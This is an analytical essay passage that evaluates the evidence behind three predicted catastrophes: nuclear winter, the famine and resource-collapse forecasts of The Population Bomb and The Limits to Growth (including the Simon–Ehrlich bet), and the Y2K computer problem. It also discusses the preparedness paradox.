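In December 1983, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published the paper that made the phrase "nuclear winter" famous. They simulated dozens of wars, including a standard case of 5,000 megatons. In many of the larger simulated wars, temperatures in the interior of continents fell to between −15°C and −25°C, even in summer. They also found that 100 megatons could have large effects if the attackers concentrated on cities, because the amount of smoke depends more on what burns than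 on the bombs' power.

Their model represented the atmosphere as a single vertical column of air, with no winds to spread the smoke unevenly and no oceans to warm the land. They acknowledged that the oceans would moderate the cooling, especially near coasts. A companion paper by biologists, with Paul Ehrlich as first author, went further and said that human extinction could not be excluded.

### Nuclear autumn and the Kuwait oil fires

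Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, used a three-dimensional model that included winds, seasons and the heat stored in the oceans, and simulated more realistically how smoke washes out of the air. They found a much milder and patchier cooling, closer to autumn than to midwinter. In *Foreign Affairs* in 1986, they wrote that the original apocalyptic conclusions could be "relegated to a vanishingly low level of probability".

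Thompson and Schneider rejected the deep freeze and the threat of extinction, but they still thought the climate effects could be serious. A short cold spell in the growing season can ruin a crop without freezing the ground, and they warned that people far from the fighting could go hungry. Some readers nevertheless took their work as a refutation of the whole idea of nuclear winter.

In early 1991 retreating Iraqi forces set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells. Sagan had warned that smoke from such fires might rise high enough to disrupt farming in much of South Asia. The smoke darkened the sky and cooled the Gulf region by several degrees, but very little of it reached the stratosphere, and Asian harvests did not fail. Sagan later admitted this mistake in *The Demon-Haunted World*.

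The failed prediction counts against Sagan's judgement about how high smoke would rise from burning oil wells, but it is weaker evidence about burning cities. The wells burned separately, each with a modest plume, while a city can burn as a single mass fire whose rising air draws in wind from every side. Wildfires provide some evidence for nuclear winter. In 2017, intense fires in British Columbia sent smoke to about 12 kilometres, and over the next two months sunlight heated the smoke and lifted it to about 23 kilometres. This confirms that soot can keep rising in this way once it is high enough, but the Kuwait smoke never reached that height.

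### Why recent models disagree

Alan Robock, Luke Oman and Georgiy Stenchikov revived the subject in 2007, when they used a modern climate model to simulate a war between the United States and Russia that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. In the simulation, the earth's average temperature fell by 7°C to 8°C and stayed far below normal for years. A related study simulated a war between India and Pakistan with a hundred Hiroshima-sized bombs and 5 million tonnes of soot, and the average fell by about 1.25°C. In 2019, a team led by Joshua Coupe simulated the war between the United States and Russia with a different model and again found severe cooling.

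The researchers gave both models the same input of 150 million tonnes of soot, so the models' agreement is good evidence about what that much soot would do, but not about whether a war would produce it.

In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos tried to calculate how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere instead of assuming an amount. They simulated the blast, fire and plume from one bomb and used the result to represent a war between India and Pakistan. In their simulations, most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, and the climate hardly changed. Robock and two colleagues objected that the Los Alamos team had modelled a suburban part of Atlanta with too little to burn, and that densely built South Asian cities would burn more intensely. The Los Alamos team stood by its conclusion in a reply.

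In 2020 researchers at Lawrence Livermore, led by Benjamin Wagman, found that the climate effects of simulated fires depended heavily on the amount of fuel. Fires with little fuel left most of their smoke in the lower atmosphere, while fires with much more could affect the climate for several years. In 2022 Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps found that moisture matters too, because plumes from firestorms reach the stratosphere only with the help of heat released by condensing water vapour.

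In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues extended the calculation to food supplies. They estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia, nearly all of them from hunger. For these figures, they used the larger soot estimates and assumed that countries would stop trading food. The figures also depend on how much grain people eat instead of feeding to animals and how quickly farmers change crops.

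The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published a study of the environmental effects of nuclear war in 2025 at the request of Congress. The committee examined each stage, from the weapons through fire, smoke and climate to ecosystems and society, and found important gaps in knowledge. It called for better data on what would burn and closer comparison of the models.

| Link in the chain | Main evidence | Main dispute |
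|---|---|---|
| Bombs set cities on fire | The firestorms in Hamburg and Hiroshima | How many bombs would hit cities, and how often a firestorm would form; Nagasaki did not have a full one |
| Fires produce soot | Measurements of burning materials and wildfires | How much fuel modern cities contain, and how much of it would turn into soot |
| Soot reaches the stratosphere | Wildfire smoke that rose in sunlight | How much soot would get high enough before rain removed it |
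| Soot cools the earth | Agreement between climate models, and cooling after volcanic eruptions | How long the cooling would last; there is less dispute about its direction |
| Cooling causes famine | Crop models and past harvest failures | How far trade, stockpiles and new crops would reduce the deaths |

### Did advocacy shape the science?

Sagan announced nuclear winter to the public almost two months before the scientific paper appeared in *Science*. He described it in *Parade*, a magazine distributed with Sunday newspapers, on 30 October 1983, and a large conference opened in Washington the next day. In *Foreign Affairs* that winter, Sagan argued for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals and suggested that a war involving somewhere between 500 and 2,000 warheads might be enough to trigger a nuclear winter.

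Critics saw the nuclear winter research as a political campaign. In *The National Interest* in 1986, the physicist Russell Seitz accused the researchers of building a simple model on doubtful assumptions and then promoting the most frightening results. The researchers' allies included opponents of President Reagan's arms build-up, to whom a climatic threat to everybody on earth was obviously useful.

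The researchers replied that they had presented the work to colleagues first, at a closed meeting of about a hundred scientists in Massachusetts in April 1983, six months before the announcement. They also thought that people had a right to know about a danger of this size while governments were still deciding what weapons to build. This is a reasonable defence of speaking early, but it doesn't justify claiming a warhead threshold, which the model could not establish. Thompson and Schneider found no sign of one.

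The charge is weaker against the hypothesis itself. How high soot rises does not depend on the authors' politics, and they published their assumptions, so other scientists could check their work. Schneider helped correct the original forecast even though he too feared the effects of nuclear war. An author's employer is also a poor guide to the result. Critics at Los Alamos work for a laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, but so does Wagman's team at Livermore, which found that serious cooling was possible with enough fuel.

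### Why only one question is closed

Physicists could settle whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere because the answer did not depend on how a war went. Nitrogen behaves the same way over every city, so one laboratory could measure the missing quantity for the whole planet. The remaining uncertainty was also small compared with the gap between any real bomb and one that could cause ignition.

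The missing quantities for nuclear winter are harder to measure. Researchers can survey how much fuel cities contain and observe smoke from large wildfires, but they cannot find out in advance how many cities a government would attack. Pessimistic assumptions don't help here as they did in LA-602, because the answer depends on how much soot is assumed. The models predict famine with a great deal of soot and almost no effect with little.

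History provides only a weak test of nuclear winter. In 1945 American air raids burned more than 400 square kilometres of 69 Japanese cities. In 2018 Robock and Brian Zambri searched temperature records for a drop caused by the raids and found no clear one. They estimated that the raids had put about half a million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, a tenth of the amount in the India–Pakistan simulation, and that it was spread over months. Such a small cooling effect would be hard to distinguish from ordinary weather variation.

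The most severe of the recent famine estimates is more than 5 billion deaths. This would be the worst disaster in history, but it would leave survivors, perhaps more than 2 billion, so it would not be Anders's naked apocalypse. The estimate also does not establish an existential catastrophe, because a climate model cannot show whether the survivors would ever recover.

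## Famine and exhausted resources: The Population Bomb and The Limits to Growth

The biologist Paul Ehrlich, first author of the 1983 paper that did not rule out human extinction after a nuclear war, had become famous for predicting mass famine even without a war in *The Population Bomb* (1968). In 1972 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *The Limits to Growth*, which used a computer model to argue that industrial growth would end in collapse. Ehrlich predicted disaster within about ten years and the MIT team within about a hundred, though people often remember the two books as a single failed prophecy.

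### Ehrlich's forecast

Ehrlich began *The Population Bomb* by declaring that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over". Reason's hostile obituary, *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026), quotes the first edition, in which he wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. He added that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. In the 1971 revision he changed "the 1970s" to "the 1970s and 1980s".

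Ehrlich's argument for this in *The Population Bomb* (1968) was mostly arithmetic. If a country has 30 births and 10 deaths a year per thousand people, its population grows by 2% a year and doubles in 35 years. Many poor countries were doubling faster than that, so they would need twice as much food and twice as many doctors within a generation just to keep living standards from falling. Medicine had caused the growth by lowering death rates. In Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, the death rate halved within a decade after the insecticide DDT arrived in 1946. Ehrlich concluded that growth could end only through fewer births or more deaths, and he saw no sign of birth rates falling far enough in most poor countries.

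Ehrlich made bolder forecasts elsewhere. The Free Press' *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong—but He Still Changed the World* quotes his prediction that at least 100 to 200 million people a year would soon be starving to death. According to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), he also said he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000, which implies a probability of 50%.

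Ehrlich had real grounds for alarm in 1968. India's harvests had failed badly in 1965 and 1966, and the United States had shipped the country nine million tons of wheat, a quarter of the American crop, in a single year. But some specialists already doubted Ehrlich's kind of argument. *Attending to history in climate change–demography research* describes how the demographer Ansley Coale used his 1968 presidential address to the Population Association of America to question the link between population and pollution. Coale pointed out that a population half the size of America's could still poison its air and water.

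### What happened to deaths, harvests and births

| Ehrlich's claim | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions starve in the 1970s, or in the 1970s and 1980s | Fewer than 9 million deaths in great famines from 1970 to 2022 |
| The world's death rate rises substantially | It fell from 12 per thousand in 1968 to 8 in 2023 |
| New crop varieties buy a decade or two at best | World cereal yields have roughly tripled since the early 1960s |
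| Most poor countries show no sign of a lasting fall in birth rates | The world average fell from about five children per woman to about 2.3 |
| The world's population doubles in about 35 years | It took about 43 years, from 3.5 billion in 1968 to 7 billion in 2011 |

The famine figure comes from the World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality*, which estimates that famine killed about 130 million people in the previous hundred years. Even if all the later deaths had occurred in the 1970s, Ehrlich's forecast would have been more than twenty times too high. The foundation also warns that famine deaths have risen again in recent years, with a severe famine in Sudan.

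These figures cover only famines that killed at least 100,000 people and leave out chronic hunger, so they cannot refute Ehrlich's claim that at least ten million people would starve in each year of the 1970s. He cited an estimate that 10 to 20 million were already starving, so his minimum forecast only required the existing toll to continue. His forecast about the death rate was much clearer, and it was wrong. Global life expectancy rose from 57 years in 1968 to 73 in 2023.

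### What Ehrlich left out

Ehrlich knew about the Green Revolution, the spread of new wheat and rice varieties, but he underestimated it. Traditional wheat grows tall, and with a lot of fertiliser its ears get so heavy that the stalks fall over. Plant breeders produced short, stiff-stemmed varieties that could carry the extra grain. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. *How the World Survived the Population Bomb* (Lam, 2011) found that world food production grew faster than population in every decade from the 1960s.

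A warning can look false afterwards because people acted on it. Earlier warnings about hunger probably deserve some credit for this success, since they had encouraged American foundations to pay for crop research. Ehrlich's book cannot have caused it, because Indian farmers gathered a record wheat crop in the spring of 1968 and the book did not come out until that May.

Ehrlich also misjudged how families would respond to lower death rates. When more children survive, parents can have fewer births and still raise the family they want. Schooling, city life and contraception also lower birth rates. Demographers call the shift from high to low death and birth rates the demographic transition. Ehrlich described how it had happened in rich countries, but wrote that most poor ones showed no sign of it. He said Costa Rica's population, for example, would double between 1966 and 1983 if the trend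 continued. But Costa Rican women were already having fewer children, and the population grew by about 60%.

A third omission was politics. The worst famine of the century, in China from 1959 to 1961, killed about 30 million people, largely because of the government's Great Leap Forward. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen showed that Bangladesh had more food per person in 1974, when it suffered a famine, than in the surrounding years. Labourers had lost their wages because of floods and could not afford the available food. Food per person cannot predict this kind of famine.

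Ehrlich's confidence affected the policies he recommended. He supported a proposal to stop food aid to countries that seemed beyond saving, including India, whose harvests were about to rise. In *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, Demsas (2026) criticises him for wanting the United States to send helicopters and surgical instruments to help India sterilise men by force. In the mid-1970s the Indian government sterilised millions of people, many under pressure. It had run its own population programme since 1952, so it is hard to say how much Ehrlich or other Western writers influenced it.

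### How World3 produces a collapse

The Club of Rome, an international group of businesspeople, scientists and officials, commissioned *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972). The study's model, World3, built on an earlier one by Jay Forrester, an MIT engineer who had founded the method of simulating systems through their feedback loops.

World3 treats the world as a single region and tracks five main quantities: population, industrial capital (factories and machines), food, nonrenewable resources and persistent pollution. Two reinforcing loops drive growth. More people have more children, and more capital produces more output, some of which people invest in more capital. Other loops work against growth, because hunger and pollution shorten lives, machines wear out, and scarce resources become harder to extract.

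Exponential growth uses up a fixed stock surprisingly fast. If a stock would last *s* years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a rate *r* each year, the stock lasts

ln(*rs* + 1) ÷ *r* years

where ln is the natural logarithm. The team's example was chromium. Known reserves would have lasted 420 years at the rate of use at the time, but only 95 years if use kept growing at 2.6% a year. Five times as much chromium would last 154 years, not 475.

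In World3, industry runs into trouble well before it exhausts its resources, because miners turn to poorer and deeper ores. While more than 60% of the original resources remain, extracting them takes 5% of industrial capital. When only 30% remain, it takes half. The model also assumes that three units of capital produce one unit of output a year and that capital lasts about 14 years. Suppose, as a simplification, that people always reinvest 30% of industrial output. The effect on 100 units of capital is then:

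| Resources left | Capital free for other production | Yearly output | Reinvested | Worn out | Change in capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95 | 31.7 | 9.5 | 7.1 | +2.4 |
| 30% | 50 | 16.7 | 5.0 | 7.1 | −2.1 |

Industry now shrinks through the same loop that made it grow. Farmers in the model depend on industry for fertiliser and machinery, so food production falls too. Population responds slowly, because a young population goes on growing for decades even if each couple has fewer children. It therefore overshoots, growing past the level the world can support. Eventually hunger and poor medical care raise the death rate.

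The "standard run" simulates a world with no major changes in policy. Industrial output per person peaks early in the twenty-first century and starts to fall by about 2015. Population starts to fall around 2030. When the team doubled the resources, pollution caused the collapse instead. In another run, described in an extract from *The Limits to Growth*, they held population constant from 1975, and industry kept growing until it ran short of resources and suddenly collapsed. The model avoided collapse only when they combined limits on population and capital with better technology.

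### The belief that the model predicted collapse by 2000

According to *Beyond the Limits*, written by three of the same authors (Meadows, Meadows and Randers), *The Limits to Growth* had concluded twenty years earlier that if trends continued unchanged, the world would reach the limits to growth "sometime within the next hundred years", so by about 2072. It had also said that people could still change those trends. Many critics have claimed instead that *The Limits to Growth* predicted disaster before the year 2000.

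The mistake probably comes from a table in the 1972 book, which shows that known oil reserves would last 31 years at the then-current rate of use, or 20 years if use kept growing. Read as a forecast, the second figure means that oil would run out in 1992. But "known reserves" are only what companies have already found and can extract at a profit, and companies have little reason to look for oil they will not need for fifty years. The team knew this and added a column for reserves five times as large. Even so, readers can easily mistake lifetimes given to the exact year for predictions.

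### What the later comparisons can show

In 2008, Graham Turner, of the Australian research agency CSIRO, compared the model with thirty years of data. He found that the world up to 2000 had followed the standard run more closely than the runs with rapid technological progress or deliberate stabilisation.

*The Limits to Growth model* (Herrington, 2022) describes a comparison of data with four scenarios from a later version of World3. The two that fitted best did not include the standard run, which had been Turner's best match. One had twice the standard run's resources and ended in a collapse caused by pollution, and the other had very fast technological progress and ended in a milder decline.

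In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted World3's parameters to fit recent data more closely. Their version still produced a collapse, with most of the peaks higher and a few years later than in the original. This supports the original result less than it seems to, because they kept the model's structure, in which a fixed stock of resources becomes steadily harder to use. That structure tends to produce a collapse for a wide range of parameters.

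All three studies mostly used data from before the predicted turning point. Theories of endless growth and of growth followed by collapse both predict that population and output will rise during that period, so the rise barely favours either. For the same reason, the absence of collapse in 2000 was no evidence against the standard run. More recent data are a better test and count slightly against the original dates. Worldwide manufacturing output per person was higher in 2022 than in 2015, whereas the standard run shows a decline over that period.

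The strongest early criticism was about technology. In 1973 researchers at the University of Sussex reported that they could postpone the model's collapse indefinitely by assuming small, steady yearly improvements in finding resources and controlling pollution. The MIT team considered it reckless to count on improvements continuing for ever. Both sides were right about the model, which shows what happens if technology improves too slowly but can't predict how fast it will improve.

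### The wager of 1980

Rising prices could be a sign of growing scarcity long before a collapse. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet that the cost of raw materials would not rise in the long run, and Ehrlich accepted. Simon thought a shortage would raise prices, which would encourage people to find new supplies, use less or switch to substitutes until prices fell again.

Simon let Ehrlich choose the materials. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and calculated how much of each metal $200 would buy. They and Simon agreed to compare the basket's value in September 1990, adjusted for inflation, with the original $1,000. If it had risen, Simon would pay the difference, and if it had fallen, Ehrlich would.

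All five metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich posted a cheque for $576.07. Using average prices for each year, Our World in Data finds that tin and tungsten fell by more than 60% and copper by around 20%, while nickel and chromium fell only slightly. Ehrlich would still have lost on those averages, but he would have paid less. If the bet had ended a year earlier, nickel and chromium would have been more expensive than in 1980.

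Ehrlich said that the bet meant nothing. In a newspaper column, Donella Meadows, who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth*, quotes him comparing Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says things are going well as he passes the tenth floor. It is fair to object to judging a long-run theory too early, and the same objection applies to people who cite World3's fit to the data. But Ehrlich had chosen the metals and accepted the ten-year term, so he had expected the result to mean something.

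### Rerunning the bet

Several researchers have asked who would have won the bet in other decades. According to HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight*, Katherine Kiel and colleagues tested 98 ten-year periods and found that Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of them. Our World in Data counted each metal separately in each decade since 1900 and found a roughly even split. Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* used 42 commodities instead of five. Simon still won the 1980s and would have won the 1990s, but after 2000 China's rapid industrialisation pushed prices up.

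The figure of 61.2% is less precise than it looks. The period from 1950 to 1960 shares nine of its ten years with the period from 1951 to 1961, so the 98 periods contain only about ten separate decades. A fair coin gives six or more heads in ten tosses about 38% of the time. The reruns therefore show that Simon could easily have lost, but not that Ehrlich had the better theory.

The longer record supports Simon. Our World in Data finds that the five metals cost about as much today as in 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. If these metals were running out, their prices should have risen over the century.

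A single bet should change an observer's mind only moderately. Suppose, using invented figures, that prices had a 60% chance of falling in a given decade if Simon was right about scarcity and a 30% chance if Ehrlich was. Someone who began undecided should be 67% confident in Simon's view after seeing prices fall. If prices had risen, she should not have dismissed his view.

Ehrlich's famine forecast is a better reason to distrust his judgement, because he expected deaths to rise enormously, and they fell. His other failed forecasts add less evidence than the same number of independent failures would, because he derived many of them from the same belief about population, and they were likely to fail together if that belief was wrong. Assessing a forecaster fairly requires many forecasts on different subjects, each with a probability.

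The outcome of a bet also depends on what is measured. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on fifteen trends, including global temperature and the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy. Each side wanted to bet on measures that favoured it, and both could have won, since the world has become warmer and people live longer.

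### Environmental doom as sin and punishment

Some critics see a religious story in predictions like these. The novelist Michael Crichton gave a well-known version in a 2003 speech. In it, people once lived in harmony with nature, as in Eden, but fell from grace by polluting it, and now face a day of judgement unless they repent by living sustainably. On this reading, consumption is the sin, and famine or a ruined climate is the punishment.

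Palladium similarly claims that the predicted disasters keep changing because many people are convinced, on spiritual grounds, that industry should bring about the end of the world, so when one predicted cause fails to do so, they adopt another. This could explain why some environmentalists dislike solutions that require no sacrifice. But many campaigners supported replacing the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, a technical fix that required very little sacrifice from consumers. Predictions also change when scientists learn more, so the changes alone don't show a religious motive.

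Thomas Malthus, the English clergyman who argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow food, provides a more direct link to religion. At the end of his essay, he wrote that God used this pressure to rouse people from laziness and develop their minds. But his theology doesn't fit Crichton's story well, because he saw scarcity as a permanent spur to effort and expected neither a final judgement nor a return to Eden.

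*Entropy and the Limits to Growth* quotes the economist Egon Tuchtfeldt, who in 1973 mocked the Club of Rome's report as part of an "apocalyptic vision" of returning to the Stone Age. He nevertheless agreed that exponential industrial growth cannot continue in a finite system. That principle is sound, but it doesn't establish when growth must stop. Ehrlich calculated that, at the then-current rate of growth, 60 million billion people would live on earth in about 900 years. He called it absurd to assume that growth would continue that long, and then argued that the next nine years would probably decide the matter. He needed separate evidence for that claim.

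Some resources do collapse. In 1968 fishing boats caught about 800,000 tonnes of cod off Newfoundland and Labrador, and by 1992 so few remained that Canada closed the fishery. Simon's argument works better for copper than for cod. The owner of a copper mine can profit by leaving ore in the ground until the price rises, but a fisherman who leaves a cod in the sea usually loses it to another boat.

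## The year 2000 computer problem

The year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, had an exact date, like William Miller's prophecy, but it came from a fault any programmer could demonstrate. Many computers stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could not distinguish 2000 from 1900. In the late 1990s, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, while some families stored food and water in case society broke down. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people still disagree about whether the repairs were the reason.

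### Why 00 came before 99

A customer who put $1,000 into a savings account in 1995 at 5% simple interest would have earned $250 by 2000. A program that stores the two years as 95 and 00 would subtract 95 from 0, get −95 years, and calculate that she owed the bank $4,750 in interest. A shop's card reader in 1999 might also reject a credit card valid until 2001, because 01 is less than 99.

Memory was extremely expensive in the 1950s and 1960s, as a special US Senate committee explained in its first report, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. Programmers saved space by leaving the "19" out of years. They expected owners to replace the machines and software long before 2000, but many owners did not.

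In principle, programmers only had to find every two-digit year and add the missing digits, but an article in The New York Review of Books called this a huge and tedious job because programs could contain dates in so many obscure places. Some programmers used a quicker method called windowing. They kept two digits but chose a pivot year, so a program might read 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. This only postpones the fault until the pivot year.

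### Why nobody knew how much would fail

Engineers had also built about 50 billion microchips into medical devices, factory controls, vehicles and other equipment, and nobody knew how many depended on the date. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2% to 3% of these embedded chips would fail. According to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the Senate committee's final report, tests in the last quarter of 1999 pointed to a rate of 0.001%. That would mean about 500,000 failures among the 50 billion chips, instead of at least a billion.

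The failures could also happen at once. Ordinary computer faults happen at different times, so a factory can usually buy from another supplier while one supplier's system is down. If a factory depends on 100 outside systems, each with an independent 1% chance of failing on the same morning, there is a 63% chance that at least one will fail. The committee's chairman, Senator Robert Bennett, warned in June 1998 that every organisation in America could fix its own computers and still have major problems.

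Bennett could not say whether Y2K would be "a bump in the road" or cause a worldwide recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*. Microsoft's chief technical officer, Nathan Myhrvold, told *Fortune* it was possible that aircraft would fall from the sky and bank computers would crash, but very hard to know whether the effect would be big or little, as quoted in Christianity Today. In early 1999 the Senate committee complained that the United States had no national plan to keep critical infrastructure running if systems failed.

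Others were much more certain. The most pessimistic expected embedded chips to fail everywhere and bring industrial society to a halt, which they called "the end of the world as we know it", or TEOTWAWKI. At the other extreme, a few sceptics, including the Australian economist John Quiggin, thought Y2K was mostly a nuisance. Quiggin argued in newspaper columns in 1999 that the danger was exaggerated. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, makes the fullest case that most of the repair money was wasted.

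Bennett and Myhrvold were more careful than Paul Ehrlich had been about famine, since they admitted how little they knew. But neither gave a probability in these remarks, so nobody can score their forecasts.

### What the repairs cost

The Senate committee collected estimates from two US government departments, the research firms Gartner Group and International Data Corporation (IDC), and a journalist at *Newsweek*.

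| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Management and Budget | US federal government | $8.34 billion |
| Department of Commerce | US government and business | About $100 billion |
| IDC | United States | $134 billion |
| Gartner Group | United States | $150 billion to $225 billion |
| IDC | World | $320 billion |
| *Newsweek* journalist | World | $500 billion |

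These figures are rough. Many organisations assumed a cost of one dollar per line of code, and some of the money went to new equipment they would have needed soon anyway.

According to IDC, the United States accounted for 42% of the spending but had only about a quarter of the world's computer assets. Americans therefore spent roughly twice as much as everyone else for the same amount of computing, though the rest of the world still spent $186 billion.

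### The bug and the end times

Programmers had discussed the bug since the 1980s, before it attracted much religious interest. Cimino (1998) noted in *Y2K fervor finds home among evangelicals* that by 1998 even mainstream American evangelicals were connecting a possible economic crisis with the end times. The televangelist Jerry Falwell suggested that God might be preparing to "confound our language", a phrase from the story of the Tower of Babel. This meets Ben Jones's strict standard for religious influence, because Falwell explicitly used a biblical text. However, scripture influenced only his interpretation of the bug, which resulted from the high price of computer memory.

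Christians who expected Christ's return reacted to Y2K in different ways. McMinn (2001), in *Y2K, The Apocalypse, and Evangelical Christianity*, identifies five ways of interpreting events that linked beliefs about the end times to particular behaviour, and three strategies that Protestant churches adopted. The evangelical writer Shaunti Feldhahn urged Christians to prepare so that they could help neighbours who had not, and hoped that this would win converts. Gary North, who wanted a society under biblical law, expected the bug to destroy every national government in the West and called it "our deliverance".

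Tapia (2002), in *Techno-Armageddon*, studied a small subculture she calls "Millennial Christians". She analysed the periodicals they read in 1999 and interviewed members that summer and again in January 2000, so she did not have to rely on what they later remembered believing. They drew on traditional doctrine, modern American interpretations of it and national Christian commentary on Y2K, and secular sources influenced them too. Her study shows in detail how believers fitted a technical problem into an existing story, but it can't show how common such believers were.

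Some people with no obvious religious motive also hoped for a collapse. J. D. Belanger wrote in *Countryside*, a magazine popular with survivalists, "My greatest fear is that Y2K will turn out to be a dud." He wanted people to learn to live with less technology. An article in *Reason* attributed the excitement to such discontent with modern society and argued that people would have reacted in much the same way if the fault had been due in 2005.

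Quiggin's comparison of countries also suggests that religion was not the main cause of the wider alarm. Italy had the same calendar and a long Christian history, but the public there was only slightly concerned. Quiggin finds widespread alarm only in English-speaking countries, where people follow news from the other English-speaking countries and rely heavily on lawsuits. Managers risked being blamed in court for any failure if they skipped the repairs, but risked very little by overspending.

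Some Christian conservatives began to reconsider their warnings during 1999, according to Religion News Service. Religion Watch (2000) found that North had removed his forecasts of a return to nineteenth-century life from his website but still published a regular "Glitch report". The Year 2000 Institute moved on to new dangers, including the conversion of European currencies to the euro.

### What failed in January 2000

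The Senate committee listed hundreds of faults around the world, though it could not verify each one or confirm that the date had caused it. In the United States, a ground station for a military intelligence satellite system failed shortly after midnight Greenwich time. Seven nuclear power plants had minor faults in systems unrelated to safety. A bank's error delayed $50 million in Medicare payments by a day, and 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down. Abroad, courthouse systems failed in Naples and Venice, a court in Bari accidentally erased its data for 1999, and dialysis machines failed in Egyptian hospitals.

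Engineers fixed most of these faults quickly, and the committee found no serious disruption anywhere. In one of the worst known failures, discovered later, a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women until May 2000. More than 150 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

The total number of faults is unknown because organisations had little reason to report them. Thirty-two countries, including Germany and Britain, reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. Bennett said that some people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their problems, according to the Deseret News. People could have hidden a broken payroll system, but not a national power failure.

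### Did the repairs prevent a disaster?

The Senate committee concluded that the spending had been necessary. It had urged organisations to make the repairs, so it had a reason to view the repairs favourably, just as Quiggin had a reason to defend his columns.

Quiggin's best evidence comes from places that did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Italians mostly limited repairs to critical systems. Eastern Europe and many poorer countries almost ignored the problem. Taskforce 2000, a British body, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year, but none of those countries suffered a serious breakdown. Small businesses and schools that had not prepared also had few problems when they reopened.

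Defenders of the repairs argue, among other things, that these countries depended less on computers. This may be true of the poorest countries, but Quiggin rightly finds it implausible for Italy. He adds that if the usual account of the fault was correct, countries with older mainframes should have had more trouble.

Another reply is that the unprepared benefited from other people's work. Late starters could use American diagnostic tools and learn from American mistakes. Multinational companies also repaired the systems in their foreign offices and pressured local suppliers. Quiggin objects that shared tools could not have replaced the device-by-device checks that experts had called essential. He also asks why Australia did not save money by copying Italy. That is a fair question for Australia, but the United States could not have waited for someone else to develop the tools.

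The committee also thought observers had underestimated how much work countries did in the last two months of 1999. Some organisations temporarily avoided the fault by turning back their computers' clocks, and others switched to manual working or kept extra staff ready. If the committee was right, some countries that seemed to have done nothing had prepared cheaply and late. This weakens the comparison with Italy but supports Quiggin's view that a cheaper response would have been enough.

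Quiggin wanted organisations to repair in advance only the few systems that could not be allowed to stop, and to "fix on failure" everywhere else, correcting faults once they appeared. He saw 1999 as an early test, because many organisations began their 2000 financial year in April or July, before they had finished their repairs, and Gartner had expected about 35% of all failures to occur in 1999. No critical failures were reported, so Quiggin's best estimate for critical failures in 2000 was zero.

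That was good evidence about accounting software but weaker about embedded chips, because Gartner expected chip failures to peak at the new year itself. The reassuring chip tests came only in the last quarter of 1999, after organisations had spent much of the money. Fixing on failure also requires somebody to notice the failure. A dead cash register is obvious, but the Sheffield computer produced believable results for months.

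### The preparedness paradox

The preparedness paradox is that a warning that prompts successful prevention looks like a false alarm afterwards. January 2000 should have been quiet whether programmers had removed a real Y2K danger or there was never much danger. The economist W. Brian Arthur illustrated this with a parable in *What Is Today's Most Important Unreported Story?* (2000). A German town pays rat preventers a great deal of money before the year 1000, no rats appear, and the town's leaders demand to know what they paid for.

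A quiet new year in a country that had repaired its computers is poor evidence about whether the danger was serious, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer is 50% confident that the danger was serious. If it was, a well-repaired country still had a 95% chance of a quiet new year, and if it wasn't, every country was certain to have one. After a quiet new year in a repaired country, her confidence should fall only to about 49%. If a serious danger would have left an unrepaired country only a 20% chance of a quiet new year, a quiet one there should lower her confidence from 50% to about 17%.

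People can use the paradox to defend mistaken warnings as well as sound ones. Quiggin observes that anyone who recommended full repairs in 1999 could be sure of an excuse, because they could credit the repairs for any lack of problems. The possibility that repairs prevented problems is therefore not evidence that they did.

The best evidence would come from comparing repaired and unrepaired copies of the same system. In a small example from the Senate committee's list, some American shops had not installed a free update to their CyberCash payment software, and it charged their customers' cards twice. The update fixed a real fault, but the damage without it was a billing error. Comparing shops with the same software also avoids the question of whether Italy depended on computers as much as America did.

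The other useful evidence is the faults programmers found during testing. A tester can set the clock on a copy of an unrepaired system to January 2000 and watch what happens. The emergency telephone system in Charlotte, North Carolina, broke down during Y2K tests on 29 December 1999. In a reply to Quiggin's *Y2K*, a later retrospective, a software engineer recalled finding faults that would have affected laboratories serving millions of patients in Queensland. To estimate the harm that repairs prevented, researchers would need many such records, with details of how long each fault would have taken to fix and whether staff could have worked without the computer.

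Hardly anyone systematically collected evidence on how serious the Y2K problem had been or whether cheaper responses would have worked. Quiggin found almost no peer-reviewed research on either question. Australia spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars on Y2K, and its government's final report on the programme was 17 pages long and did not compare costs and benefits.

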